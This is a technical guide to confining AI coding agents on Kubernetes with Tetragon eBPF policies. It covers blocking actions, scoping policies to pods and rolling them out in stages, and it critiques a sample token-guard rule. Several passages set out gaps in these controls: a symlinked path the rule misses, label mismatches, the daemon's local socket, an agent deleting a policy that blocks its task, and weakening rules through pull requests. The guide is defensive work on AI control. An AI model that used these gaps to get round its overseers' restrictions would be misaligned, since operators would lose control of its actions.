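Killing the process at an earlier step can help. The introductory policy kills `cat` at `fd_install`, after the kernel has opened the file but before `cat` has read it, so the contents stay secret. But a process killed this early can still change files. When Haesbaert killed `touch` as it opened a file that didn't exist yet, an empty file remained. On Btrfs, another thread of the same process could occasionally write to a newly opened file before the process ended. Returning an error from the check on opening prevents that write, because the process never receives a file descriptor.

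### Using both actions

To make sure the operation doesn't complete, Tetragon's documentation recommends combining `Signal` with `Override`. The following rule applies both to the `write` case, for files in an example directory:

```yaml
  kprobes:
  - call: "security_file_permission"
    syscall: false
    args:
    - index: 0
      type: "file"
    - index: 1
      type: "int"                # 2 for a write, 4 for a read
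    selectors:
    - matchArgs:
      - index: 0
        operator: "Prefix"
        values: ["/srv/records/"]
      - index: 1
        operator: "Equal"
        values: ["2"]
      matchActions:
      - action: Override         # the check fails, so no data moves
        argError: -1
      - action: Signal           # the process ends
        argSig: 9
```

`Override` protects the file on every filesystem, including Btrfs, and SIGKILL ends the process before it can respond to the error. Deleting or renaming a file doesn't trigger this check, so the directory needs more rules on functions such as `security_inode_unlink`, which the kernel calls before it deletes a file.

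Some examples in the documentation instead send SIGKILL from `sys_write` and use the `FollowFD` action to record which file each descriptor refers to. Tetragon's *Release notes* list `FollowFD` as deprecated, and Prasetya reports that current versions no longer accept it. These examples also rely on a signal alone, so the write may still happen.

When a rule applies both `Override` and `Sigkill`, the program shouldn't see the error from `Override`, because the kernel kills it before its own code runs again. Tetragon's *Policy Enforcement* tests such a rule by running `cat /etc/shadow` in a pod, and the only result is exit code 137 (128 plus 9, the number of SIGKILL). The lack of an error message is therefore not evidence that `Override` failed. Prasetya's guide shows the same test with `cat` first printing "Operation not permitted", which is hard to reconcile with how Linux handles a pending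 SIGKILL.

The log can also be misleading. In Tetragon's test, it contains three `read` lines before the process exits. These lines show that the hook ran, but not that `cat` received any data. Tetragon's *Filename access* explains that in a policy that reports the check's return value, 0 means the kernel allowed the operation.

### Hooks for four common actions

The kernel's security checks provide a suitable hook for each of an agent's main actions. According to How Tech, a newsletter on systems programming, `security_bprm_check` runs before each new program starts and `security_socket_connect` runs before each outgoing connection. `security_file_open` runs before the file operation itself, according to Aqua Security's *security file open*. For writes, Isovalent's *File Monitoring with eBPF and Tetragon (Part 1)* uses `security_file_permission`.

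| Action | Hook | Does `Override` act before the effect? | What the program experiences with `Override` | What happens with SIGKILL alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a program | `security_bprm_check` | Yes | `execve` fails, and a shell reports that it can't run the command | The process ends before the new program's code runs |
| Open a file | `security_file_open` | Yes, but a newly created file may remain | The call fails and returns no file descriptor | The file may open, but the process ends before the call returns |
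| Write to a file | `security_file_permission` | Yes | `write` fails | The data may reach the file, depending on the filesystem |
| Connect to a server | `security_socket_connect` | Yes | `connect` fails | The first packet may leave, but the process ends before the call returns |

New files are an exception because Linux creates a missing file before it runs the check on opening. A rule against creating files therefore needs a separate hook, such as `security_inode_create`.

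For connections, the example policy in Tetragon's guide instead sends SIGKILL when a process reaches `tcp_connect`. When `curl` in the pod `xwing` tries to reach `ebpf.io`, the log shows the connection attempt and then `curl` being killed, while a request to another service in the cluster succeeds. Since Tetragon can't override `tcp_connect`, the kernel may still send the packet that opens the connection. `curl` is killed before it sends its request, so a file it was about to upload should not leave the pod, but the attempt may be visible to the outside server.

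A rule on `security_socket_connect` can block the connection before any packet leaves. It is harder to write because this function receives the destination as a `sockaddr`, while Tetragon's documentation describes address conditions for the types `sock` and `skb`. An operator should check that the installed version of Tetragon can compare addresses at this hook.

### Denial through LSM hooks

Overriding a `security_` function has much the same effect as using a Linux security module (LSM). Normally, the function calls each active module in turn, and the kernel refuses the operation if any of them returns an error. An eBPF program attached to an LSM hook adds one more check to this process. It can only add restrictions, since AppArmor can still refuse an operation that the program allows.

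LSM hooks are designed for access control, unlike the helper behind `Override`, which comes from fault testing. The Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* describes their use for system-wide auditing and mandatory access control, meaning rules that ordinary programs can't lift. They also don't need the kernel's error-injection option. Haesbaert calls them the preferred way to restrict access in Elastic's container product. Elastic considered SIGKILL only for older kernels and for processors on which eBPF programs couldn't yet use LSM hooks.

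Tetragon added LSM hooks in version 1.2, according to its *v1.2.0 Releases notes*, but its documentation defines `Override` for kprobes and uprobes, and its LSM examples only record events. An operator who wants a rule under `lsmhooks` to refuse an action needs to test it on the installed version. A kprobe on the matching `security_` function is the better-documented option.

### Killing or refusing an agent's command

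When an attacker takes over an ordinary server program, killing the process also removes the attacker's foothold. Killing an agent's command usually achieves less because the harness is still running, and the model can use it to run another command seconds later. The rule therefore has to work on every attempt, whether it kills the process or returns an error.

An error gives the agent more information. The harness passes the message "Operation not permitted" to the model, which can then choose another approach or tell the user that it lacks access. It may also retry with other programs. If the rule names the protected file rather than a particular program, these attempts also fail and mainly waste time and model calls. The model might also mistake the refusal for an ordinary file-permission problem and try to change the permissions, which won't help because the rule doesn't depend on them.

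The error number a rule returns can affect what the agent does next. One of Tetragon's examples returns −2 when a program opens `/etc/passwd` and uses `NoPost` to suppress the event. Error 2 means "No such file or directory". An agent that receives this error for a project file may create a replacement or rewrite the code that refers to it, and the operator has no event to explain why. EPERM is better for most rules about agents, but it doesn't identify the rule that the model broke. Explaining the denial requires software outside the kernel.

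Returning an error also lets the program continue, and it may not handle the error well. For example, a Python script might copy files to a backup directory and then delete the originals. If a rule blocks the copy and the script ignores the error, it goes on to delete the only copies. SIGKILL would have stopped the script before the deletion.

But a kill can itself cause damage, because the program has no chance to save its work or remove temporary files. If the rule kills `git` halfway through an operation, for instance, `git` may leave behind a lock file that blocks later `git` commands until someone deletes it. The agent also gets less information, usually only exit code 137 or the word "Killed". Linux also uses SIGKILL when a machine or container runs out of memory, so the agent might treat the kill as a memory failure and run the job again in smaller pieces.

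The effect of SIGKILL also depends on which process makes the forbidden call. If a shell command makes it, SIGKILL ends that command and the harness continues. But some harnesses read and write files within their own process, so the same rule would end the harness and lose any part of the conversation it hadn't saved. Kubernetes would normally restart the container, and the agent may trigger the rule again if it resumes the same task.

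Prasetya describes such a crash loop for any workload that reads a protected file itself, and suggests exempting processes 0 and 1 with `followForks: true`. This is risky for agents because the harness is often process 1 in its container and `followForks` extends the exemption to its children, so the rule would no longer apply to the commands the agent runs. The pattern is better suited to its original use in Tetragon, detecting people who enter a running container with `kubectl exec`, because their processes don't descend from process 1.

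`Override` alone seems the better default for agents because it stops the action and leaves the harness running, even if the harness made the call. SIGKILL is worth adding where no legitimate task needs the action, such as connecting to `docker.sock`, or where a program could do harm by continuing after an error. Running the rule in monitoring mode first shows which programs it would affect.

### When Tetragon itself stops

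Tetragon's daemon loads the rules, but the kernel applies them without involving the daemon in each decision. By default, the rules disappear when the daemon exits, so an upgrade or a crash would leave the AI agent without these restrictions until Tetragon is running again.

The option `--keep-sensors-on-exit`, available since version 1.2, prevents this. Tetragon's *Persistent enforcement* explains that the policy stays active because Tetragon has pinned it, or given it an entry in a special filesystem, under `/sys/fs/bpf/tetragon`. The kernel keeps a pinned eBPF program loaded after the process that loaded it exits. In the documentation's test, an operator loads the introductory policy, stops Tetragon, and runs `cat /tmp/tetragon`, and the kernel still kills `cat`.

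When Tetragon restarts, it moves the existing directory to `/sys/fs/bpf/tetragon_old`, loads the policies in its configuration, and then removes the old directory, so the old rules stay in force while the new ones load. If a policy added by hand with `tetra` is not in that configuration, the operator has to load it again.

Tetragon's documentation says that no events arrive while the daemon is down. The kernel can still kill or refuse an agent's commands during this time, but the log won't show what the agent attempted. An operator who needs a complete record should pause the agent while the daemon is down.

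Persistence also makes mistakes harder to undo, because stopping Tetragon no longer turns off a faulty rule. If the rule kills a program that the machine needs, the operator has to restart Tetragon with a corrected policy or remove the pinned entries. A rule that covers only certain pods may not apply to one that starts while the daemon is down, because the kernel normally gets the list of those pods' containers from the daemon. Pinned entries are also lost in a reboot, because the special filesystem that holds them exists only in memory, so Tetragon then has to load its policies again before the agent's pod starts.

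## Applying policies to a Kubernetes cluster

Every node in a cluster has its own kernel, so Tetragon has to load each policy on every node where an agent might run. The operator writes one file, and Kubernetes distributes it to the nodes. Whether the policy restrains a particular agent depends on the agent's pod, the node's kernel and whether Tetragon was ready when the pod started.

### From a file to the kernel

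Tetragon's installation guide uses Helm, a package manager for Kubernetes. Once the operator has added the Cilium project's package repository, one command installs Tetragon:

```bash
helm install tetragon cilium/tetragon -n kube-system
```

Helm creates a DaemonSet, a Kubernetes object that runs one pod on every node, including nodes that join later. Each pod contains the Tetragon daemon and a helper that prints its events. The daemon runs in a privileged container, which has nearly all the powers of root on the node, because it couldn't load eBPF programs otherwise.

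Helm also starts the Tetragon Operator, a program that registers Tetragon's custom resource definitions. These specify the fields that the API server should accept in a tracing policy. The command `kubectl explain tracingpolicy.spec.kprobes` prints the fields for the installed version, which is a quick way to check an example written for another release.

When someone runs `kubectl apply` on a policy file, the following happens:

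1. The API server checks the file against the definition and stores the policy.
2. The Tetragon daemon on each node, which watches the API server for policies, receives a copy.
3. The daemon picks an eBPF program for the type of hook and converts the selectors into entries for eBPF maps.
4. The kernel verifies the program and loads it.
5. The daemon attaches the program to the hook, and the kernel starts applying the rule.

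Tetragon's container image includes general-purpose programs that its developers compiled in advance. Each policy supplies the data these programs work on, so Tetragon doesn't normally compile a new program for each policy.

The message "created" from `kubectl` confirms only that the API server stored the policy. To see which policies a node has loaded, the operator runs `tetra tracingpolicy list` in that node's Tetragon pod. The example output in Tetragon's *Enforcement Mode* lists one policy that covers a single Kubernetes namespace and uses 7.53 MB of kernel memory, and another that covers the whole cluster and uses 4.25 MB. The list also shows each policy's state and whether it enforces or only monitors.

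### Which pods a policy covers

A `TracingPolicy` without further conditions applies to every process on every node, including Kubernetes' own components and programs outside any container. A rule that kills processes for reading access tokens would therefore kill the many legitimate programs that read them.

Tetragon's *Kubernetes Identity Aware Policies* describes three ways to narrow a policy. A `TracingPolicyNamespaced` object has the same contents as an ordinary policy but covers only the pods in its own Kubernetes namespace. A `podSelector` field limits a policy to pods with certain labels, and a `containerSelector` field limits it to containers with certain names.

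The documentation demonstrates all three with a rule that kills any process that calls `lseek` on file descriptor −1. `lseek` moves the position in an open file, and descriptor −1 doesn't exist, so the call normally returns a harmless error. With the namespaced version loaded in `default`, Tetragon kills a Python process that makes the call in a pod there, but the same call in another namespace only returns the error. The killed Python session was already running when the operator loaded the policy, so a new policy also covers existing pods.

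The container test uses a pod with two containers, `main` and `sidecar`, and kills Python only in `main`. If an agent's harness runs in one container and the commands that the model requests run in another, a strict rule that applies only to the second container can kill a command without any risk to the harness.

For most agents, a namespace is a safer boundary than a label. Anyone who can edit a pod's labels may be able to take it out of a policy, and a developer can forget to add the label. A namespaced policy covers whatever runs in its namespace, and a pod can't move to another namespace after it starts. This protection holds only if the agent can't create pods in other namespaces.

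#### Matching a kernel event to a pod

The kernel records the cgroup of every process, and each container normally has its own cgroup, but the kernel has no record of pods, labels or Kubernetes namespaces. The Tetragon daemon therefore gets the pods' labels and namespaces from Kubernetes, works out which cgroups belong to the pods that a policy selects, and stores the cgroups' identifiers in an eBPF map. When a hook runs, the eBPF program looks up the current process's cgroup identifier in that map and ignores the event if the identifier isn't there.

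Tetragon identifies which pod an event came from in the kernel, so it can block an operation before it finishes. If the daemon had to identify the pod, the operation would often finish first.

The kernel event carries part of the container's identifier, whose first 31 characters appear in the log's `docker` field. The daemon uses this partial identifier to find the container, then adds the pod's details, including the name shown in the log, to the event.

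### When coverage of a new pod begins

A policy that covers everything on a node applies to a new pod from its first instruction, because the eBPF program does not check a list of cgroups. For a policy limited to certain pods, the daemon by default learns about a new pod from the API server, and Tetragon's *Runtime Hooks* warns that this can delay the policy. The container may start running before its cgroup is in the map.

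The delay matters most for short-lived sandboxes that run a script as soon as they start. The Kubernetes project that Narasimha uses for sandboxes also offers pre-warmed pools, where the delay matters less because a pod has usually been idle for a while before it receives code from a model.

Runtime hooks remove the delay. These hooks belong to the container runtime, the program that starts containers on a node, and are unrelated to the kernel hooks in a policy. Just before a container starts, the runtime launches a program, `tetragon-oci-hook`, which sends the container's name and cgroup to the daemon. The container starts only after the daemon updates its map. In a sample log in Tetragon's *Configure Runtime Hooks*, the exchange takes about two milliseconds.

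The hooks are an option at installation:

```bash
helm install tetragon cilium/tetragon -n kube-system \
  --set rthooks.enabled=true \
  --set rthooks.interface=nri-hook
```

The `nri-hook` setting is for the containerd runtime and uses a plug-in interface that is on by default from version 2.0. Version 1.7 needs a configuration file change to turn it on. The CRI-O runtime uses `oci-hooks` instead.

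If the daemon doesn't respond, the hook program times out, after ten seconds in the sample log, and by default the container fails to start. This prevents a pod from starting without a rule meant for it while the daemon is down, which may happen even when policies are pinned. Containers in Tetragon's own namespace are exempt because Tetragon could never start otherwise.

The drawback is that a Tetragon outage also stops unrelated pods from starting. Operators can exempt more namespaces by name or by pattern, but should not exempt the agents' namespace. A careless pattern can undo the protection, because `.*` matches every namespace and an unanchored pattern can match any part of a name.

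Even with the hook, the operator can't assume that every policy is active, because a successful exchange shows only that the daemon is running and has registered the container. The operator can put an essential policy's file in the directory that Tetragon reads at start-up (`/etc/tetragon/tetragon.tp.d` by default). Loading the policy then doesn't depend on the API server, and `kubectl` can't remove it.

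### The sandbox-token-guard policy

Narasimha includes a tracing policy that protects service account tokens in sandboxes running code written by a model. A service account is an identity that Kubernetes gives to a program, and its token is a file that Kubernetes places in the pod by default. Any process that can read the file can make requests to the API server with that account's permissions.

The policy, with comments added and the layout expanded, is:

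```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v1alpha1
kind: TracingPolicy              # not tied to one namespace
metadata:
  name: sandbox-token-guard
spec:
  podSelector:                   # only pods with this label
    matchLabels:
      app.kubernetes.io/component: agent-sandbox
  kprobes:
  - call: "security_file_open"   # kernel's check on opening a file
    syscall: false               # an internal kernel function
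    args:
    - index: 0                   # first argument: the file
      type: "file"
    selectors:
    - matchArgs:
      - index: 0
        operator: "Prefix"       # path starts with either value
        values:
        - "/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io"
        - "/var/run/secrets/eks.amazonaws.com"
      matchActions:
      - action: Sigkill          # end the process
```

The first path is the usual location of the Kubernetes token. The second is where Amazon's Kubernetes service (EKS) puts a token that gives access to Amazon's cloud.

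The hook section is valid, and its structure matches the working example in Tetragon's documentation. `security_file_open` is an internal function whose first argument is the kernel's record of the file, so `syscall: false` and the type `file` are right. A copy of the policy needs the `kprobes:` line, because without it the file isn't valid YAML and `kubectl` rejects it.

#### The path and the symbolic link

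The paths are a more serious problem. In many container images, including those based on Debian, `/var/run` is a symbolic link to `/run`. When a program opens `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount/token`, the kernel follows the link before it reaches `security_file_open`. Tetragon reads the path from the kernel's record of the opened file, and that path begins with `/run/secrets/kubernetes.io`. Neither value in the policy is a prefix of it, so the rule doesn't match, the program reads the token and Tetragon logs nothing.

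The same rule works in an image where `/var/run` is a real directory, so an operator could test it successfully on one image and then deploy it on another where it has no effect. Listing the path both with and without `/var` fixes this.

The `token` file in the token's directory is also a link, to a file in a subdirectory named after the time of the last update. This lets Kubernetes replace all the files at once. `Prefix` still matches because the beginning of the path stays the same, but `Equal` with the full path of `token` would never match.

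The list of locations is also incomplete, because neither value covers `/var/run/secrets/pods.eks.amazonaws.com`, where EKS Pod Identity puts its token. Pod Identity is a newer way to give pods access to AWS, and Narasimha recommends it elsewhere in the design.

#### The label, the missing token and gVisor

Narasimha's example sandbox has the label `app.kubernetes.io/component: agent-sandbox` on the `Sandbox` object, but not in its pod template. `podSelector` matches labels on the pod, which Kubernetes controllers usually copy from the template, so the policy may not select the sandbox. Running `kubectl get pods -n agent-sandboxes -l app.kubernetes.io/component=agent-sandbox` shows whether the pod has the label. If it doesn't, the operator can add the label to the template.

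The sandbox also sets `automountServiceAccountToken: false`, so it has no token to steal. This is better protection than the Tetragon rule, but it also limits the rule, because the kernel returns "No such file or directory" for a missing file before it reaches `security_file_open`. In one of the paper's attack examples, Tetragon kills a script that looks for a token in a sandbox without one. The script would more likely get that error and continue, without Tetragon reporting anything.

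To detect such attempts, an operator can mount a decoy file at the token's location. Opening the decoy triggers the rule and gives the script at most a worthless string.

The example creates a further mismatch by putting gVisor, a second kernel, between the sandbox and the host. Tetragon's rule runs in the host kernel, which receives requests from gVisor rather than from the script, so the hook may never run with the path the rule expects. If the rule did match, SIGKILL would kill a gVisor process and might end the whole sandbox.

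In the design as written, the rule therefore mainly guards against configuration mistakes, such as starting a sandbox in a standard container with a token mounted. It is still worth having because mounting a token in a sandbox is an easy mistake to make and a serious one.

#### Whether SIGKILL is enough

For this rule, SIGKILL is mostly sufficient, because opening a token file doesn't change it and the process dies before it can read the file. Adding `Override`, which Tetragon recommends when an operation must not complete, also stops the process's other threads from using the file in the moment before the process ends.

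A revised version for standard containers keeps the same hook and changes the rest:

```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v1alpha1
kind: TracingPolicyNamespaced
metadata:
  name: sandbox-token-guard
  namespace: agent-sandboxes     # covers every pod here
spec:
  options:
  - name: "policy-mode"
    value: "monitor"             # report only, for now
  kprobes:
  - # copy call, syscall and args from the policy above
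    selectors:
    - matchArgs:
      - index: 0
        operator: "Prefix"
        values:
        - "/run/secrets/"
        - "/var/run/secrets/"
      matchActions:
      - action: Override
        argError: -1
      - action: Sigkill
```

The shorter prefixes cover all the token locations above, and two values fit within the limit for kernels older than Linux 5.3. These prefixes may also match unrelated files, since some images keep other data under `/run/secrets`, which is one reason for starting in monitoring mode.

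### Introducing a policy in stages

In monitoring mode, Tetragon evaluates the policy and reports matches but does not apply `Override` or send signals. The operator can set the mode in the policy, choose it when loading the policy with `tetra`, or change it while the policy is running. A later choice replaces an earlier one, so a running policy may not be in the mode its file specifies. The list of loaded policies shows each policy's current mode.

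The operator should trigger a match deliberately before waiting for real ones. For the token rule, this means starting a test pod in the sandbox namespace with a token mounted, opening the token with `cat`, and checking that an event appears. Without this test, an empty log could mean either that no agent has opened a token or that the rule can't match anything. The original paths, for example, can't match on a Debian-based image, so the log would stay empty. The operator should repeat the test on each base image that the agents use.

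After that, the policy can run in monitoring mode while agents do their normal work. An export filter on the policy's name makes the matches easier to review. For each match, the operator can check the program, its arguments and its parent to decide whether the action was legitimate. Some matches will be innocent, because Kubernetes client libraries often look for a token automatically, and a script may open one even though its author, human or model, didn't ask for it. In a sandbox, the right response is usually to remove the token.

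Tetragon's *Threat Model*, which describes how attackers might interfere with the tool, recommends testing policies on representative workloads outside production. This is harder for agents than for ordinary servers because an agent may run different commands for the same task, and its behaviour may change with a new model. A week without problems is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for a web server, which does much the same thing every day. Running the agent repeatedly through its most varied tasks, and again after each model change, is a better test. The operator should also check Tetragon's count of lost events, since a review of the log will miss any match that was never recorded.

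To begin enforcing, the operator can add a second policy with a different name, the mode `enforce` and a `podSelector` for a label such as `token-guard: enforce`. This policy restricts only pods with that label, while the monitoring policy continues to cover the rest. Agents whose work is easy to repeat are the best first choice, because a killed process can lose data.

Another way is to change the mode on one node:

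```bash
tetra tracingpolicy set-mode --namespace agent-sandboxes \
  sandbox-token-guard enforce
```

The command applies to a single daemon, so other nodes stay in monitoring mode. It is useful for a short trial, but Kubernetes doesn't store the change, and the node should return to the mode in the policy when the daemon restarts.

If the agents on the trial pods still complete their tasks, the operator can switch the main policy to `enforce` and delete the trial copy. Teams that use Argo CD to keep their clusters in sync with files in a Git repository can make the change in those files and have a colleague review it.

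To undo the change, the operator sets the mode back to `monitor`. This lifts the restriction on every node but keeps the events that may explain what went wrong. Deleting the policy would lose those events. With Argo CD, the operator also has to correct the version in the repository, or Argo CD may restore the faulty one. When a rule needs new conditions, the operator can load the new version under another name before removing the old one, so that protection is not interrupted.

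### Who may change policies

An attacker who can modify Tetragon's policies through the API server could delete a rule, loosen it, or add one that floods the log with false alarms. This threat has a severity of critical, the highest in Tetragon's threat model, because the changes affect the whole cluster.

Kubernetes controls who can read and change policies through role-based access control (RBAC), which gives each account a list of permitted actions on each type of object. The Tetragon project recommends that only security and operations teams be able to read policies, since anyone who reads a policy can also see what it doesn't cover. Fewer people should be able to change policies, and important changes may need approval from more than one person.

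The agent's service account should have neither permission. RBAC rules can only grant access, so the agent has none unless somebody grants it. The usual mistake is to give it the built-in `cluster-admin` role or a role with a wildcard for all object types. Tracing policies are ordinary Kubernetes objects, so both roles include the right to delete them. Even without malicious intent, an agent might delete a policy that keeps blocking its task, as a way to fix the problem.

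For an agent account called `ops-agent` in the namespace `agents`, the operator can check with:

```bash
kubectl auth can-i delete tracingpolicies.cilium.io \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:agents:ops-agent
```

The answer should be "no", and the same should hold for creating and editing policies, including namespaced ones.

Some other permissions give an agent indirect control over Tetragon. An agent that can run commands in other pods could run `tetra` inside Tetragon's own pod, and one that can edit DaemonSets could remove Tetragon from the cluster. Narasimha excludes the permission to run commands in pods, along with access to secrets, token creation and RBAC objects, because each leads to wider privileges.

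Narasimha also adds an admission policy, a check that the API server makes on each change before storing it. The policy prevents agents from modifying Deployments and StatefulSets in namespaces whose names begin with `kube-`. It doesn't cover Tetragon, which runs in `kube-system` as a DaemonSet, or tracing policies, which are another type of resource. The operator has to add both types to the policy to protect them.

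An agent may also be able to get around RBAC through Git. Narasimha has agents propose changes to approved repositories through pull requests, which people review. If the tracing policies are in one of those repositories, a hurried reviewer might accept a change that weakens them. It is safer to keep the policies in a repository the agent can't write to.

On each node, the daemon also accepts commands through a local socket, normally `/var/run/tetragon/tetragon.sock`. Any process that can open the socket can change policies without going through Kubernetes. By default, only the user and group that run the daemon have access. Tetragon's documentation advises against running other containers under the same IDs and against exposing this interface on a network port in production. Older versions of the documentation give port 54321 on the local machine as the default, so it is worth checking whether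 an existing installation uses it. The agent's pod should not mount directories from the node, and Kubernetes' "restricted" security standard prevents such mounts.

The Tetragon Operator also needs protection because it has privileged access to the API server. The Tetragon project recommends running it only on the nodes that host the Kubernetes control plane. Cloud services usually don't let customers run pods on those nodes. The nearest equivalent is then a separate group of nodes with no AI agents.

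### Failed loads and kernel upgrades

The API server can reject a policy with a misspelt field, but it can't check whether a kernel function exists on a particular node. It accepts a policy that names a missing function, and the policy fails only when the daemon tries to attach the program. In a cluster with several kernel versions, the same policy can work on one node and fail on another.

Kubernetes starts an agent's pod even if a tracing policy has failed to load, and the agent then runs without that restriction. The operator therefore has to check the policy's state on every node. Even an "enabled" policy may not block anything, for example because it contains a wrong path, so the operator also has to test that the forbidden action is blocked.

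A working policy is most likely to break when the kernel is upgraded. Cloud services can replace nodes automatically, and a new node may run a newer kernel that renames or changes the hooked function. The DaemonSet still installs Tetragon on that node, so the cluster can look healthy while the rule is missing there.

A safer upgrade starts with one new node that has a taint, a Kubernetes mark that keeps ordinary pods away. Tetragon's pod and a test pod need permission to run there despite the taint. The test pod attempts each action that the policies forbid. If every attempt fails, the operator removes the taint and lets agents onto the node. If any succeeds, the agents stay on the old nodes while the operator corrects the policy. Clusters that add nodes automatically need the same test on each new node, or should at least use only node images that have passed it.

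## Where the rules come from

Somebody has to decide what a policy should block, and express that as hooks, paths and addresses, before a test pod can show whether the policy blocks it. Operators can write a rule by hand, adapt a published example, derive it from a record of what the agent does, or have a language model write it. These methods start from different information, so they tend to go wrong in different ways.

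### What projects ask of their agents

Many software projects keep instructions for coding agents in files called `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the harness passes to the model. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined these files in 64 popular public repositories to see how many of the instructions an operating system could enforce. ActPlane itself is a rule engine for agents that also uses eBPF, but it has its own rule language and doesn't use Tetragon.

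The researchers collected the files in May 2026. Language models divided the text into 2,116 statements and labelled each one, and human reviewers checked a sample of 100. Of the statements, 1,361 were policies, which require, forbid or set a condition on something the agent does. The rest described the project.

| What enforcing the policy takes | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the agent's reasoning or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
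| Inspecting file contents | 38% | Use `const` rather than `let` |
| Checking one event | 29% | Don't push directly to the branch `main` |
| Checking several events together | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

The last three rows make up the 83% of policies that concern observable actions or contents. Kernel rules can enforce far fewer of them, because Tetragon can match a file's path but can't tell whether the code inside follows a convention. The study assigns such policies to linters, which are programs that check source code. That leaves 607 policies, or 45%, and more than a third of those depend on earlier events.

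Most policies also leave out information that a rule needs. Only 26.4% of the observable policies are self-contained, meaning that the text names every command, path and pattern. Another 64.2% depend on the project. For example, a policy about running the tests cannot be enforced until someone finds out which command runs them. The remaining 9.4%, such as a ban on updating dependencies without approval, depend on the current task. Most of the self-contained policies concern file contents, and the published percentages imply that only about 80 of the 607 policies that the kernel could enforce are self-contained.

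Even self-contained policies can be harder to enforce than they look. The study counts the ban on pushing to `main` as a self-contained policy about a single event. But `git push` without further arguments sends the current branch, so the word `main` may not appear in the command. The Git server receives the branch name with the push, so it can refuse the push far more reliably.

These files contain developers' working instructions, and the sample is weighted towards recent projects about AI agents. An operator's security requirements are probably easier to turn into kernel rules, since more of them concern a particular file, socket or server.

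### Writing by hand

Someone writing a rule by hand starts with something worth protecting and works out how a program could reach it. They then find the kernel checks on those routes, declare the checks' arguments, and fill in the paths and the action. The earlier rule for `/srv/records/` needs one hook for writes and another for deletions, so someone who knew only about the write hook would leave the files open to deletion with `rm`.

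Tetragon's warning that policy authors need kernel knowledge applies to eBPF security tools in general. *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms* (Kostopoulos, Tsakonas and Markakis, 2026) reviewed 54 studies and found that 46 of the systems required low-level programming expertise. Tetragon operators don't have to write C, but they still have to know which kernel function to name in a policy.

Hand-written rules usually fail because the author overlooked something. Narasimha's token policy, for example, misses the token on Debian-based images. A reviewer would catch this only if they knew about the symbolic link, but a test reveals it immediately. The test should also include a permitted action close to the forbidden one, such as reading another file under `/run`, to check that the rule isn't too broad.

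The main advantage of writing rules by hand is that they can forbid something the agent has never done. They are also short enough for another person to read and question.

### Adapting published examples

Tetragon's *Policy Library* lists examples with their purpose, a log filter and sample output. Its documented policies only observe. Several entries need no policy because the ordinary `process_exec` events already contain the information. Tetragon also links to a larger collection of policies contributed by its users, which are valid but haven't been selected for suitability.

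An operator starts with the closest example and changes whatever depends on the original setting. The library's policy for outbound connections, for instance, needs the cluster's own address ranges. To block the connections as well as report them, the operator has to add an action and check that the hook supports it.

The assumptions behind an example are harder to adjust. One entry reports programs run from `/tmp`, where attackers often put malicious programs before starting them. A coding agent may also run programs from there routinely. `go test` normally compiles a Go project's tests into a temporary directory and runs them from there, so a blocking version of the rule would stop the agent from testing its work. The rule would also miss `python /tmp/script.py`, because the program being run is Python, which is stored elsewhere.

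Other policies in the library suit agents better. Some report when kernel modules or eBPF programs are loaded, and an ordinary agent needs to load neither. Another reports when an unprivileged process creates a user namespace, in which the process holds administrator powers it doesn't have outside. The Tetragon project cites a Google report that 44% of exploits required this step. Most agents don't need to create user namespaces, but a browser that an agent starts for testing may create one for its sandbox.

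Copied rules can also stop working in newer versions of Tetragon. Some published examples rely on `FollowFD`, an action that current versions reportedly reject, so an operator should test a published policy on the installed version even if it once worked as described.

### Learning from recorded behaviour

Recording a program and allowing only what it did is an old idea. O'Reilly's *Automated Systrace Policy Creation* describes it for systrace, an earlier tool for restricting system calls. In its example, the operator runs `systrace -A` with `inetd`, a server that starts other network services, then uses each service and shuts `inetd` down. This produces a policy that lists every system call `inetd` made. The method works because `inetd` offers only a few services, so the operator can try them all.

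SUSE, a Linux company, applies the same idea to Kubernetes in its Security Runtime Enforcer. In the learning phase, the tool records which programs each workload starts and proposes an allow-list. It records only programs that start after it is running, so SUSE recommends switching learning on and then restarting the workloads. Once an operator approves the allow-list, the tool can report violations or block them. It uses its own policy format, not Tetragon's.

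#### From a record to an allow-list

Suppose a coding agent maintains a billing service written in Python. The operator loads monitoring policies on the hooks that the final rules will use, restarts the agent's pod, and collects events for two weeks. Using the same hooks matters because `process_exec` may show the path used to start a program, such as `/bin/bash`, while on a Debian image the kernel's check uses the path of the file behind the link, `/usr/bin/bash`.

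The shortened record leads to these entries:

| Recorded activity | Entry in the allow-list |
|---|---|
| Started `/opt/harness/agent`, `/usr/bin/bash`, `/usr/bin/cat`, `/usr/bin/git`, `/usr/lib/git-core/git-remote-http` and `/usr/bin/python3.12` | The same six paths |
| Wrote to `/workspace/billing/tax.py`, `/workspace/billing/test_tax.py` and `/tmp/pytest-41/log.txt` | Anything under `/workspace/` or `/tmp/` |
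| Connected to 192.0.2.10 (Git server) and 192.0.2.20 (gateway to the model) | The same two addresses |

The operator has to use judgement for the files. A list of exact names would fail as soon as the agent created a new source file or the test program moved on to `/tmp/pytest-42`. Allowing writes to the two directories avoids this, but it also permits many writes that never occurred during the recording.

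For the programs, the policy looks like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v1alpha1
kind: TracingPolicyNamespaced
metadata:
  name: billing-agent-programs
  namespace: billing-agent
spec:
  options:
  - name: "policy-mode"
    value: "monitor"             # report only, for now
  kprobes:
  - call: "security_bprm_check"  # runs before a program starts
    syscall: false
    args:
    - index: 0
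      type: "linux_binprm"       # the program about to start
    selectors:
    - matchArgs:                 # programs on the list may start
      - index: 0
        operator: "Equal"
        values:
        - "/opt/harness/agent"
        - "/usr/bin/bash"
        - "/usr/bin/cat"
        - "/usr/bin/git"
        - "/usr/lib/git-core/git-remote-http"
        - "/usr/bin/python3.12"
      matchActions:
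      - action: NoPost
    - matchActions:              # any other program is refused
      - action: Override
        argError: -1
```

A listed program matches the first selector and starts without generating an event, while any other program is checked against the second. A similar rule can limit writes. A Kubernetes NetworkPolicy can restrict the pod's connections. It is simpler than a tracing policy and doesn't kill the process.

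The record includes `git-remote-http`, which Git starts to contact a server over the web and which a human author could easily forget. It includes the harness only because the operator restarted the pod during the recording. Without the restart, the harness would have started before the recording and been left off the list, and enforcement could then stop the container from starting the next time.

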